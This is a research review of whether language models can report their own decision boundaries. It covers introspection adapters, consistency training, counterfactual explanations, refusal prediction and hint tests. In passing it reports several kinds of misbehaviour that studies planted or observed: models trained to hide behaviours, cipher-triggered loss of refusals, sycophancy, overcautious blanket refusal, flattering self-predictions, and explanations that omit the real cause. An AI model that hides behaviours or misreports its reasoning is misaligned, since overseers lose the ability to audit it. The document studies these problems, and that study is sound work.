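Researchers can train models to report behaviours that they don't report unprompted. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra parameters, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. When tested on behaviours not used to train the adapter, Qwen3 models with such an adapter were right 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without it, they were right less than 10% of the time at every size.

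The adapter also worked on models quite unlike those it was trained on. The benchmark AuditBench contains 56 models, each with a hidden behaviour that it has learned not to admit. With ten guesses per model, an AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

Even with an adapter, models may report a behaviour without its condition. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. A program that condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses identified the loss of refusals in 57.8% of runs, but none of the answers mentioned the cipher.

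Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a separate adapter for each model they examined, using the model's own fine-tuning data. They compared it with Shenoy and colleagues' adapter on seven planted behaviours and one model with nothing hidden. They counted a question as a success if at least one of five answers was right. Their adapter succeeded on 66% of questions on average, and the older one on 39%. Confident reports of behaviours that didn't exist made up 29% of the new adapter's answers and 59% of the older one's. For two of the behaviours, at least 99% of the older adapter's answers were such false reports.

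Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the adapter at several stages of a model's training, as the model learned to answer in French whenever a rare marker appeared in the prompt. The adapter succeeded on at most 8% of questions before the model had properly learned this, and on more than half afterwards. This suggests that the adapter's reports depend on what the model has learned and don't just repeat the training data.

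However, the graders didn't require an answer to include the trigger, and none of the target descriptions stated it. For the model that switched to French, for example, the target description was that it writes in French rather than English. The 66% therefore measures how well models can name planted behaviours, and it may greatly overstate how well they can describe the boundary.

### Making descriptions and behaviour agree

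Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so nothing rewards a model for describing its decisions correctly. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose to reward agreement between the two directly. Their argument covers many kinds of consistency, including models' accounts of their internal computations. In its simplest form, the training would maximise

*L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]*

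Here L(θ) measures how well a model with parameters θ does on its ordinary training task. The x's are related prompts, the y's are the model's own answers, and φ scores how consistent those answers are. E averages over the answers the model might give, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

To train a model to describe its boundary, one prompt would ask for the decision condition and the others would ask for decisions. The score φ could then be minus the number of decisions that the stated condition predicts incorrectly. Plunkett and colleagues train models on accurate reports with a similar aim. Pres and colleagues suggest that the approach could also help models state the laws behind scientific predictions, such as the predictions of Vafa and colleagues' planetary model.

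Suppose a language model is learning to make the lender's decisions and describe them. Its ordinary score is minus the number of wrong decisions among the 100 applicants. The table shows the total for four possible outcomes.

| The model's decisions and description | Wrong decisions | Mismatches with the description | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the lender's rule and states it exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
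| Follows the lender's rule but states "income at least 7 and debt at most 5" | 0 | 10 | −5 | −20 | −30 |
| Follows "income at least 7 and debt at most 5" and states it | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Refuses everyone and says so | 28 | 0 | −28 | −28 | −28 |

The exact description is always best, but the model may not find it. If it can find only the simpler condition, then with a λ of 2 it does better by changing ten decisions to fit that condition than by leaving the description inaccurate. The description would then be accurate, but the model would make worse lending decisions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to understand an existing model, because the boundary may change while they are trying to describe it.

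Pres and colleagues distinguish training that changes descriptions to fit behaviour from training that changes behaviour to fit descriptions, and note that a training step can hold either the descriptions or the behaviour fixed. Shen and colleagues did something similar when they tested each proposed trigger on a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so the model couldn't earn rewards by acquiring new triggers. Holding decisions fixed is harder when the same parameters produce both the decisions and the description, so researchers would then need to measure the decisions again after training.

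The last row of the table is a trivial solution. With λ at 3, refusing everyone scores better than following the lender's rule with an inaccurate description. Pres and colleagues expect problems of this kind, such as models becoming overly cautious to avoid contradicting themselves. They recommend combining consistency with ordinary training, or limiting how far the model can drift from its earlier behaviour. Either could work, but the table shows that the result depends on how the two goals are balanced.

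They also accept that consistency could reduce some capabilities, particularly on tasks where a model should adapt to context, and they leave open how large the reduction would be. They think a somewhat less accurate model could be worth having in high-stakes settings if its explanations were reliable. That trade might suit a lender better than the applicants its simpler rule misjudges.

Consistency can also reinforce bad behaviour. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which it made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. If people judge whether a description matches the behaviour, training may reward descriptions that are merely plausible. When the description states a decision condition, a program can avoid that problem by applying the condition to new inputs and counting the errors.

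## Asking language models where their boundary lies

Few boundaries that people care about come from planted rules. To check a model's description of an ordinary boundary, researchers can first map the boundary by asking the model for a decision on every possible input. This works only for tasks with few possible inputs.

### What a mapped boundary looks like

In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) mapped how models label inputs after learning a task from examples in the prompt. The prompt listed pairs of numbers with labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", then asked for the label of a new pair. They repeated this for 2,500 new pairs on a 50-by-50 grid. In the simplest task, a straight line could separate the two labels.

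Standard classifiers trained on such examples produced smooth boundaries, but the language models produced ragged ones, with patches of one label inside the other's region. The models ranged from one with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Larger models tended to label test pairs more accurately, but their boundaries weren't clearly smoother. The boundaries also changed when the researchers shuffled the examples, renamed the labels or stored a model's parameters less precisely.

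A model can have high accuracy and still have a ragged map because the test pairs came from the same clusters as the examples, while the grid also covered the space between and around them.

If a model's boundary is ragged, the nearest counterfactual may be unrepresentative of how the model usually decides. Suppose the lender's model also approved, as an exception, the applicant with income 5 and debt 3. This applicant would become the minimal counterfactual for the refused applicant with income 5 and debt 4, at half the distance of the next nearest. The counterfactual would be valid, but anyone who concluded from it that a difference of 2 between income and debt is enough would be wrong about the other seven applicants with that difference.

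Training can smooth the boundary. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on tasks with straight boundaries, its maps were also smoother for tasks with curved boundaries or more than two labels. Fine-tuning a model only on the examples from one prompt didn't help.

Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can break up a boundary at a much finer scale. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) constructed cases where a model's decision was nearly tied, then made tiny changes to the internal representation of the input. The resulting maps were highly fragmented. Nobody could describe such detail in words, but it matters only for inputs almost exactly on the boundary.

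### Counterfactuals checked against a complete map

Mayne and colleagues mapped the boundaries of seven models on questions that the models answered from general knowledge:

- **Income:** does a person of a given age and education earn more than $50,000 a year? (1,920 combinations)
- **House prices:** does a house with a given area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost more than $1.5 million? (1,600 combinations)
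- **Heart disease:** does a patient of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have heart disease? (1,936 combinations)

The maps recorded only what each model decided, so it didn't matter whether the models were right about real people or houses. After each decision, the researchers asked the model to revise the input so that its answer would have been the opposite. In a separate copy of the conversation, they asked for the smallest revision that would reverse the answer. In that prompt, they explained Gower's distance and told the model that the result should fall "just the other side of your internal decision boundary".

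With a complete map, the researchers could find the nearest input that really did reverse the decision. They defined the excess distance of a valid counterfactual as

*d(x, x′) − d(x, x\*)*

Here x is the original input, x′ is the model's counterfactual, x\* is the nearest valid counterfactual and d is Gower's distance. For the lender's refused applicant, this quantity is 0.33, the amount by which income 10 and debt 1 overshot.

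The average excess distance leaves out invalid counterfactuals, so it means little without the share of counterfactuals that were valid. The table shows both, averaged over the seven models.

| Dataset | Valid, no demand for a small change | Excess distance | Valid when asked for the smallest change | Excess distance | Exactly minimal when asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
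| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When the prompt didn't ask for a small change, OpenAI's o3 always gave valid counterfactuals, but on average they overshot by 16% of the data's span for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When the prompt did ask for the smallest change, no model found it in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

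A model could produce this pattern without knowing where its boundary is. In the lender's grid, two simple strategies require knowing only that income helps and debt hurts. The first always names the most extreme applicant on the other side, which is income 10 and debt 1 for anyone the lender refused, and income 1 and debt 10 for anyone it approved. This is valid for all 100 applicants, with an average excess distance of 0.41. The second changes income or debt by one unit in the right direction. This is valid for only the 15 applicants next to the boundary, but for them it is minimal.

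The results for house prices were similar. o3's unconstrained answers had an excess distance of 0.42, while Llama 3.3 70B's attempts at the smallest change were valid only 10% of the time. Mayne and colleagues say that the small edits sometimes succeeded because the original input was already close to the boundary.

On the income task, some models could probably estimate where their boundary was. When asked for the smallest change that would flip its answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave a valid counterfactual 67% of the time, and three other models did so about half the time. One year of age or one level of education is a tiny step on that grid, so a single step would rarely have flipped the answer. However, the models' estimates could have come from general knowledge about who earns $50,000.

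The trade-off between validity and minimality persisted when the researchers made the models' outputs more random. For Llama 3.3 70B on house prices, it also persisted under three other distance measures and 20 rewordings of each request.

### Why the models miss

To find a minimal counterfactual, a model needs a stable boundary, a way to compare distances and the ability to predict its own decisions. Mayne and colleagues examined whether the lack of any of these could explain the failures.

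They tested stability by asking Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings. Its decisions changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals were invalid under every wording. An unstable boundary therefore can't explain most of this model's failures on this dataset. Instability could matter more for tasks like those of Zhao and colleagues, where the order of the examples changes the map.

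To test whether the models could compare distances, the researchers gave them a house and asked which of four others was closest to it. The reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were right at least 98% of the time, and o3 was always right. The other models scored between 58% and 72%, so trouble with distances may have contributed to their failures, but it can't explain o3's failures.

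The remaining possibility is self-prediction. The researchers read 30 reasoning traces from the larger of two DeepSeek-R1 models and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own decisions. Instead, the model reasoned about what generally makes houses expensive and often treated the boundary as another model's.

They then gave the same model a six-step plan that required it to propose at least five revised houses and predict its own answer for each. In one trace, the model cited its "internal model" and predicted that removing 500 square feet from a 10,000-square-foot house would probably bring the price below $1.5 million. Such predictions were often wrong, and the plan raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

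This evidence suggests that poor self-prediction is the main cause, but it comes mostly from one model, and a reasoning trace may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The models that don't write out reasoning were also at a disadvantage. The prompt told them to reply with only the revised data, so they couldn't try out several candidates in writing.

Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. Plunkett and colleagues had success when they trained models on accurate reports, which fits this explanation.

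### Larger models and other tasks

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals, but Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues found a strong relationship with model size in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). They asked ten open models to edit a text as little as possible so that the model's own decision about it would change. The two tasks were to judge whether a film review was positive and whether one statement followed from another. The table shows how often models from the Qwen 2.5 family succeeded, averaged over three ways of prompting.

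| Parameters | Film reviews | Whether a statement follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 26% | 64% |
| 7 billion | 74% | 84% |
| 14 billion | 80% | 87% |
| 32 billion | 89% | 94% |
| 72 billion | 87% | 94% |

Across all ten models, each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. But the Qwen models improved mostly below 14 billion parameters, and not at all between 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model whose size Mayne and colleagues report has 27 billion parameters, so they may have tested models that were already past the point where size helps.

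That doesn't explain why the success rate was around 90% in one study and 20% to 36% in the other, when both asked for minimal changes. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Anyone who knows the language can make a review more positive, and replacing a few words can move it well past the boundary. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising".

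That edit is probably larger than necessary, but nobody can try every possible review to find the smallest edit. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore measured how much of the original text survived, and they say this doesn't show whether a counterfactual is the smallest possible. A high score on their test means that a model can cross its boundary with a fairly local edit, not that it can identify where the boundary is.

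Their results also showed a milder version of the trade-off. One of their prompts told the model to pick out the words behind its decision and then change only those. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, this prompt preserved more of the text than one that continued the original conversation, but its success rate was 82% rather than 94%. Across the study, the word-picking prompt also usually led to more edits in passages that people had marked as evidence, which made the counterfactuals more plausible but not more reliable.

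Model size is also an unreliable guide to the quality of counterfactuals once developers compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found that compression generally made counterfactuals worse, and that larger compressed models sometimes did worse than smaller uncompressed ones.

Testing several candidate counterfactuals is a more dependable remedy. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) that counterfactuals from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters could be faithful and were easy to verify. Their *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the work to models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that the counterfactuals didn't always change the model's decision. They solved this by generating many varied candidates and checking each on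 the model, which was on average 16 times faster than SHAP. Mayne and colleagues cite *Mind the Gap* as evidence that models typically give valid counterfactuals, which is more favourable than the paper's own summary.

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being valid and the attempts are independent, 14 attempts give a 96% chance of at least one valid counterfactual. A model that keeps making the same small edit would need more attempts. The outside check makes the result reliable even if the model has no information about its boundary, because the model only has to supply guesses. That may be enough for an applicant who only wants a correct answer.

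### Predicting refusals

Many language models refuse requests they judge harmful, so they have a boundary between what they will and won't answer. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. The test used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, grouped by how often the model actually refused.

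| Model | Overall | Never or rarely refused | Usually answered | Usually refused | Always or nearly always refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 96.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 98.9 |

Gondil separates two reasons for wrong predictions. Sensitivity is how well a model's predictions distinguish requests it will refuse from those it will answer. Bias is a tendency to predict one outcome too often. The formulas are

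*sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)*

*bias = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))*

H is the share of refused requests for which the model predicted a refusal, and F is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted one. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A negative bias means the model predicts refusal too often.

Suppose two models each refuse 100 requests and answer 100. The first predicts refusal for 90 of the requests it refuses and 10 of those it answers, which gives it a sensitivity of 2.56, a bias of 0 and an accuracy of 90%. The second predicts refusal for 99 of the requests it refuses and 40 of those it answers. Its sensitivity is almost the same, at 2.58, but its bias is −1.04 and its accuracy is only 79.5%. Llama's result was similar to the second model's. Its sensitivity of 3.29 was slightly higher than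 Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but its bias was −0.86 and it often predicted refusals that didn't happen.

High overall accuracy doesn't require much self-knowledge here, because most of the requests were easy to classify. Gondil sorted them into five levels of harm and reports refusal rates of 0.3% for the middle level and 57% for the next level up. If a model also answered everything below those two levels and refused everything above them, someone could predict about 93% of its decisions from the harm levels alone.

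The requests that a model sometimes refused are closer to its boundary, but there were few of them: 75 for GPT-5.2, between 32 and 38 for each Claude model, and 18 for Llama. Lower accuracy on these requests is also partly unavoidable. If a model refuses one of three wordings, the same prediction for all three can be right at most two-thirds of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better than that, so its predictions may have partly distinguished the wordings it would refuse, but with so few requests this could be chance.

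If a model refuses a request 30% of the time at random, someone who knows that rate exactly can still get only 70% of yes-or-no predictions right. A better answer would be "I refuse this about three times in ten." Three attempts are too few to check that claim, because a request with a true refusal rate of 30% has a 34% chance of never being refused in three attempts. Some requests near the boundary therefore probably ended up in the "never or rarely refused" group.

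Gondil also found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that models are rarely undecided. But with three wordings per request, the rate is normally 0, one-third, two-thirds or 1, so the gap is mostly a result of the study's design.

The answer also depends on what counts as a refusal. Models often decline part of a request and help with the rest. Gondil's main analysis counted these responses as refusals if the model mostly declined. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%.

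Stated confidence can show which predictions to trust, but only for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 85% of its predictions the highest confidence, and 98.3% of those were right. Llama's highest-confidence predictions were right 76.3% of the time, less often than its predictions overall.

Repeating a question is another way to find borderline cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models for verdicts on 2,939 personal conflicts and nearly 30,000 altered versions. When a model gave inconsistent verdicts on repeated runs of the original, it was more likely to change its verdict on an altered version. The correlation was modest, from 0.23 to 0.49 depending on the model.

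### Self-prediction in newer models

The models that Mayne and colleagues and Gondil tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides the closest evidence on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would behave in a certain way under different conditions, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer about a given school subject when a user objected. These questions concern rates rather than the exact location of a boundary, but a model that knew its boundary should be able to say which conditions make a behaviour more likely.

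The researchers also checked whether the predictions contained anything specific to the model. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with models' measured behaviour, averaged over nine evaluations.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
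| The model about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI in general, and the newest models' self-reports weren't significantly more accurate than those of smaller models. Models also showed a flattering bias, predicting less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own tendencies.

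In some of the evaluations, self-knowledge could add little because the models all behaved alike. On questions of factual knowledge, for instance, they mostly did poorly on the same subjects. But models differed a great deal on tests of whether agents follow company policies, and their self-predictions were still weak. The newest models ran with little or no reasoning, so they might predict their own behavior better with more.

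Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour helped them predict that behaviour but also changed it. The fine-tuned model was then partly describing the model as it was before fine-tuning. Pres and colleagues' proposal has the same problem of a moving boundary.

### Giving the model its condition

If a model can't report its decision condition, an operator might try to supply one in the prompt, such as "answer only if you are at least 80% sure". The operator would then know the condition in advance, provided the model followed it.

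*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested whether several open models follow a rule for when to answer. Each prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct, and the rule implied a threshold probability for giving it. When the required threshold rose by 40 percentage points, the threshold implied by the models' decisions rose by only 7 to 31 points in two model families and fell in a third. The decisions also changed gradually with the stated probability instead of switching sharply at the threshold. Some models gave their own confidence about as much weight as the stated probability, so they may have departed from the rule partly because they didn't accept that figure.

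Stronger models may follow such conditions more closely. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presented equivalent decisions as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of error, and as a bet. For example, a threshold of 80% is equivalent to a bet that wins $1 or loses $4, which breaks even at an 80% chance of winning. The strongest model came closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models' thresholds changed with the presentation, and many models needed a higher probability to act when the decision was presented as a bet.

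Models can also keep to a threshold that nobody gave them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts and estimated their chance of success. A single threshold on that estimate, allowing for how much money the model had at the time, correctly predicted nearly all of each model's decisions. "Accepts if its estimated chance of success is high enough" was an accurate decision condition. But researchers worked out the threshold from the decisions, and applying the condition to a new contract requires first asking the model for its estimate.

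## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model

A model that can't locate its decision boundary may still give explanations that help an observer predict its decisions. Researchers test this in four steps:

1. A model decides a case and explains its decision.
2. An observer sees the case and the decision, but not the explanation, and predicts how the model will decide a related case.
3. The observer reads the explanation and predicts again.
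4. The researchers give the related case to the model and check both predictions.

The observer is usually another language model. The rise in its accuracy from the first prediction to the second is called simulatability gain. An observer who is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

*normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

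If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, so the normalised gain is 0.3. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions worse. In the lender's grid, a reader who expects the lender to refuse everyone gets 72 of the 100 decisions right, and one who reads "approves if income is at least 7 and debt at most 5" gets 90, so the normalised gain is 18/28, or 0.64.

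A high gain doesn't mean the model decides well. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but an accurate statement of it would show an auditor exactly where the model refuses too much or too little.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied this test to 18 models from five families. Five language models, including four of the 18, made the predictions. Six of the seven datasets describe people, such as patients who may have heart disease or employees who may be about to leave their jobs. From these, the researchers paired existing records that differed in at most two features, instead of editing records one feature at a time, which can create impossible people, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. The seventh dataset consists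 of computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs.

Explanations improved the average prediction for all 18 models, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Explanations after which all five predictors were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
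| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The researchers call the explanations in the last column "highly misleading". However, their definition doesn't require that any predictor was right beforehand, so some of these explanations may only have failed to correct a mistake.

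Within the Qwen family, the gain rose steadily with size, but the commercial models showed no such trend. The highest gain, 36.5%, came from a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters. Extra reasoning made little difference.

Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated how much for two models by asking each question repeatedly. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so most of the remaining error came from behaviour that was consistent enough to predict.

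The gain also depended on the subject, averaging 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the driving dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma model made predictions worse. These dilemmas include the one in which GPT-5.2 stayed on course on principle, killing four men instead of four women, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar reason. Both models spared the women each time, and neither mentioned sex in its explanation. Each model answered each version only once, so a reversal in one model could be due to chance, but the same reversal in both is less likely to be.

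In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and explained that her executive job was the most critical factor. It reversed its prediction for a divorced black woman with the same job, although its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both features changed, so we can't tell from this pair which one mattered. Across the income dataset, changes in education and occupation were more likely than other changes to produce highly misleading explanations, but changes in race, sex or age were not. The researchers found little sign that the models were hiding social bias, and concluded that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features.

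### How much a model's own explanation adds

A plausible explanation from any source might help a predictor, so to test for privileged access, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family, with differences calculated before rounding.

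| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations, but the latter still provided 88% to 95% of the same gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that any capable model could have supplied. Compared with another model's explanation, a model's own explanation led to roughly 0.5 to 1.2 more correct predictions per 100.

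An example shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5 cited low pay and a junior job for someone of her age and education. The related employee had been there longer and had a higher degree, and GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they read that model's own explanation, but were wrong when they read the other model's.

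So the explanations did contain information specific to each model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues interpret this as privileged access, but their comparison doesn't establish it, because the substitute explanations came from models that were explaining their own decisions and hadn't studied the target's behaviour. An outsider who had seen many of GPT-5.2's decisions might also have noticed how much weight it gives to time at the company.

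*Would this change your answer?* gave the outsider that opportunity by training both models on the same records of the target's behaviour, and the target's advantage disappeared. The two results are compatible if models can describe some of their own tendencies but an outsider can learn the same things from enough examples. (Experiments that alter a model's internal activity test for introspection more directly.)

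*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a larger difference on questions about short passages. When a predictor read the step-by-step reasoning of the small model Llama 3 8B, its accuracy at predicting Llama's own answers rose by 24.0 points, and its accuracy at predicting other models' answers rose by an average of 18.2 points. Explanations written after the answer raised accuracy by only 3 to 4 points across the three models tested.

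The large gains from reasoning may be partly due to the experiment's design, because the related question was about the same passage and the reasoning sometimes nearly answered it. In one example, the predictor had to say when an office was founded, and the reasoning already included the observation that the passage never mentioned that office. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found the opposite ranking for Qwen models, whose short explanations helped more than their reasoning. The reasoning was over five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find.

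### People and machines as predictors

An explanation that helps a machine predict a model's answers may not help people predict them. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked people to infer from an explanation how GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 would answer related questions, leaving out any question that the explanation didn't settle. For example, GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich was hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said it wasn't hard to find.

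On yes-or-no questions, the inferences matched the models' answers about 80% of the time. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, the match rate fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect bad explanations. They found no correlation between how plausible people found an explanation and how well it predicted the model's answers. Training models to write explanations that people approve of might therefore not make the explanations more accurate. But the researchers didn't compare these predictions with predictions made without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped.

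In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions, first without explanations and then with them. Accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a normalised gain of only 0.05 that could be due to chance. Average confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Because the explanations came second, practice may have contributed to both increases.

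Machine predictors appeared to benefit much more. Average accuracy rose by about 15 points for GPT-4.1 and about 31 points for the weaker GPT-3.5. But unlike the human participants, these models could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. Much of the increase came from the models guessing more often.

GPT-4.1 made a guess on 77% of one set of questions without GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and on 92% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86% to 88%. The extra guesses were probably on harder questions, so the explanations may have helped by more than those two points. The 15-point rise in overall accuracy still isn't comparable with the human result. The machine and human predictions also matched only about 60% of the time, so neither is a good substitute for the other in this task.

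Participants did worst when the altered question reversed a condition that the original answer depended on. For example, GPT-4 answered no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. In the altered question, someone had changed the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. On such questions, participants were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than tossing a coin. Hong and Roth found from participants' comments that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied to the new question, but often didn't address the condition that had changed.

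### Behaviour with a less obvious cause

The records that Mayne, Kang and colleagues used have about ten named features, so it is fairly easy to guess what might matter. *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations of stranger behaviour. The researchers built a system that looks for unexpected responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to describe a function that returns random whole numbers. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model answered 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and in one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

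The researchers asked two Qwen models to explain such behaviour. Five predictors then judged whether particular edits would change it. The predictors did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. Training the models on explanations from the investigations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the trained models confidently described changes that often had no effect.

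The models were better at learning a narrower task. After training on tens of thousands of yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change their behaviour, both did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. For the smaller model, the researchers also tried a penalty that kept its ordinary responses almost unchanged during training. The penalty avoided the shifting decision boundary that complicated Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning, but it didn't improve the predictions.

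The questions covered only relatively clear cases, in which an edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points or by no more than 15. Someone also had to propose each edit, and anyone who can propose one and has access to the model can test it directly.

### Planting a hint

An older kind of test plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) both use this test. A typical hint is that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B only with the hint, the hint changed the decision, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

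A hint test examines one known feature and one crossing of the decision boundary. It can expose a serious omission in a model's explanation, but an explanation that mentions the hint may still describe the rest of the decision badly. *Would this change your answer?* cites work by Hase and Potts (2026) in which a training method improved results by 35 points in hint tests but only 2 points on more general questions.

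Counting admissions alone can also be misleading, so a fair test needs both cases where the hint changed the answer and cases where it didn't. In one of the hint tests in *Would this change your answer?*, users gave their own opinion about who was at fault in a dispute. When Claude Opus 4.8 explained the Qwen models' answers, it always attributed them to the user's opinion, so it was right only when the opinion had changed the answer.

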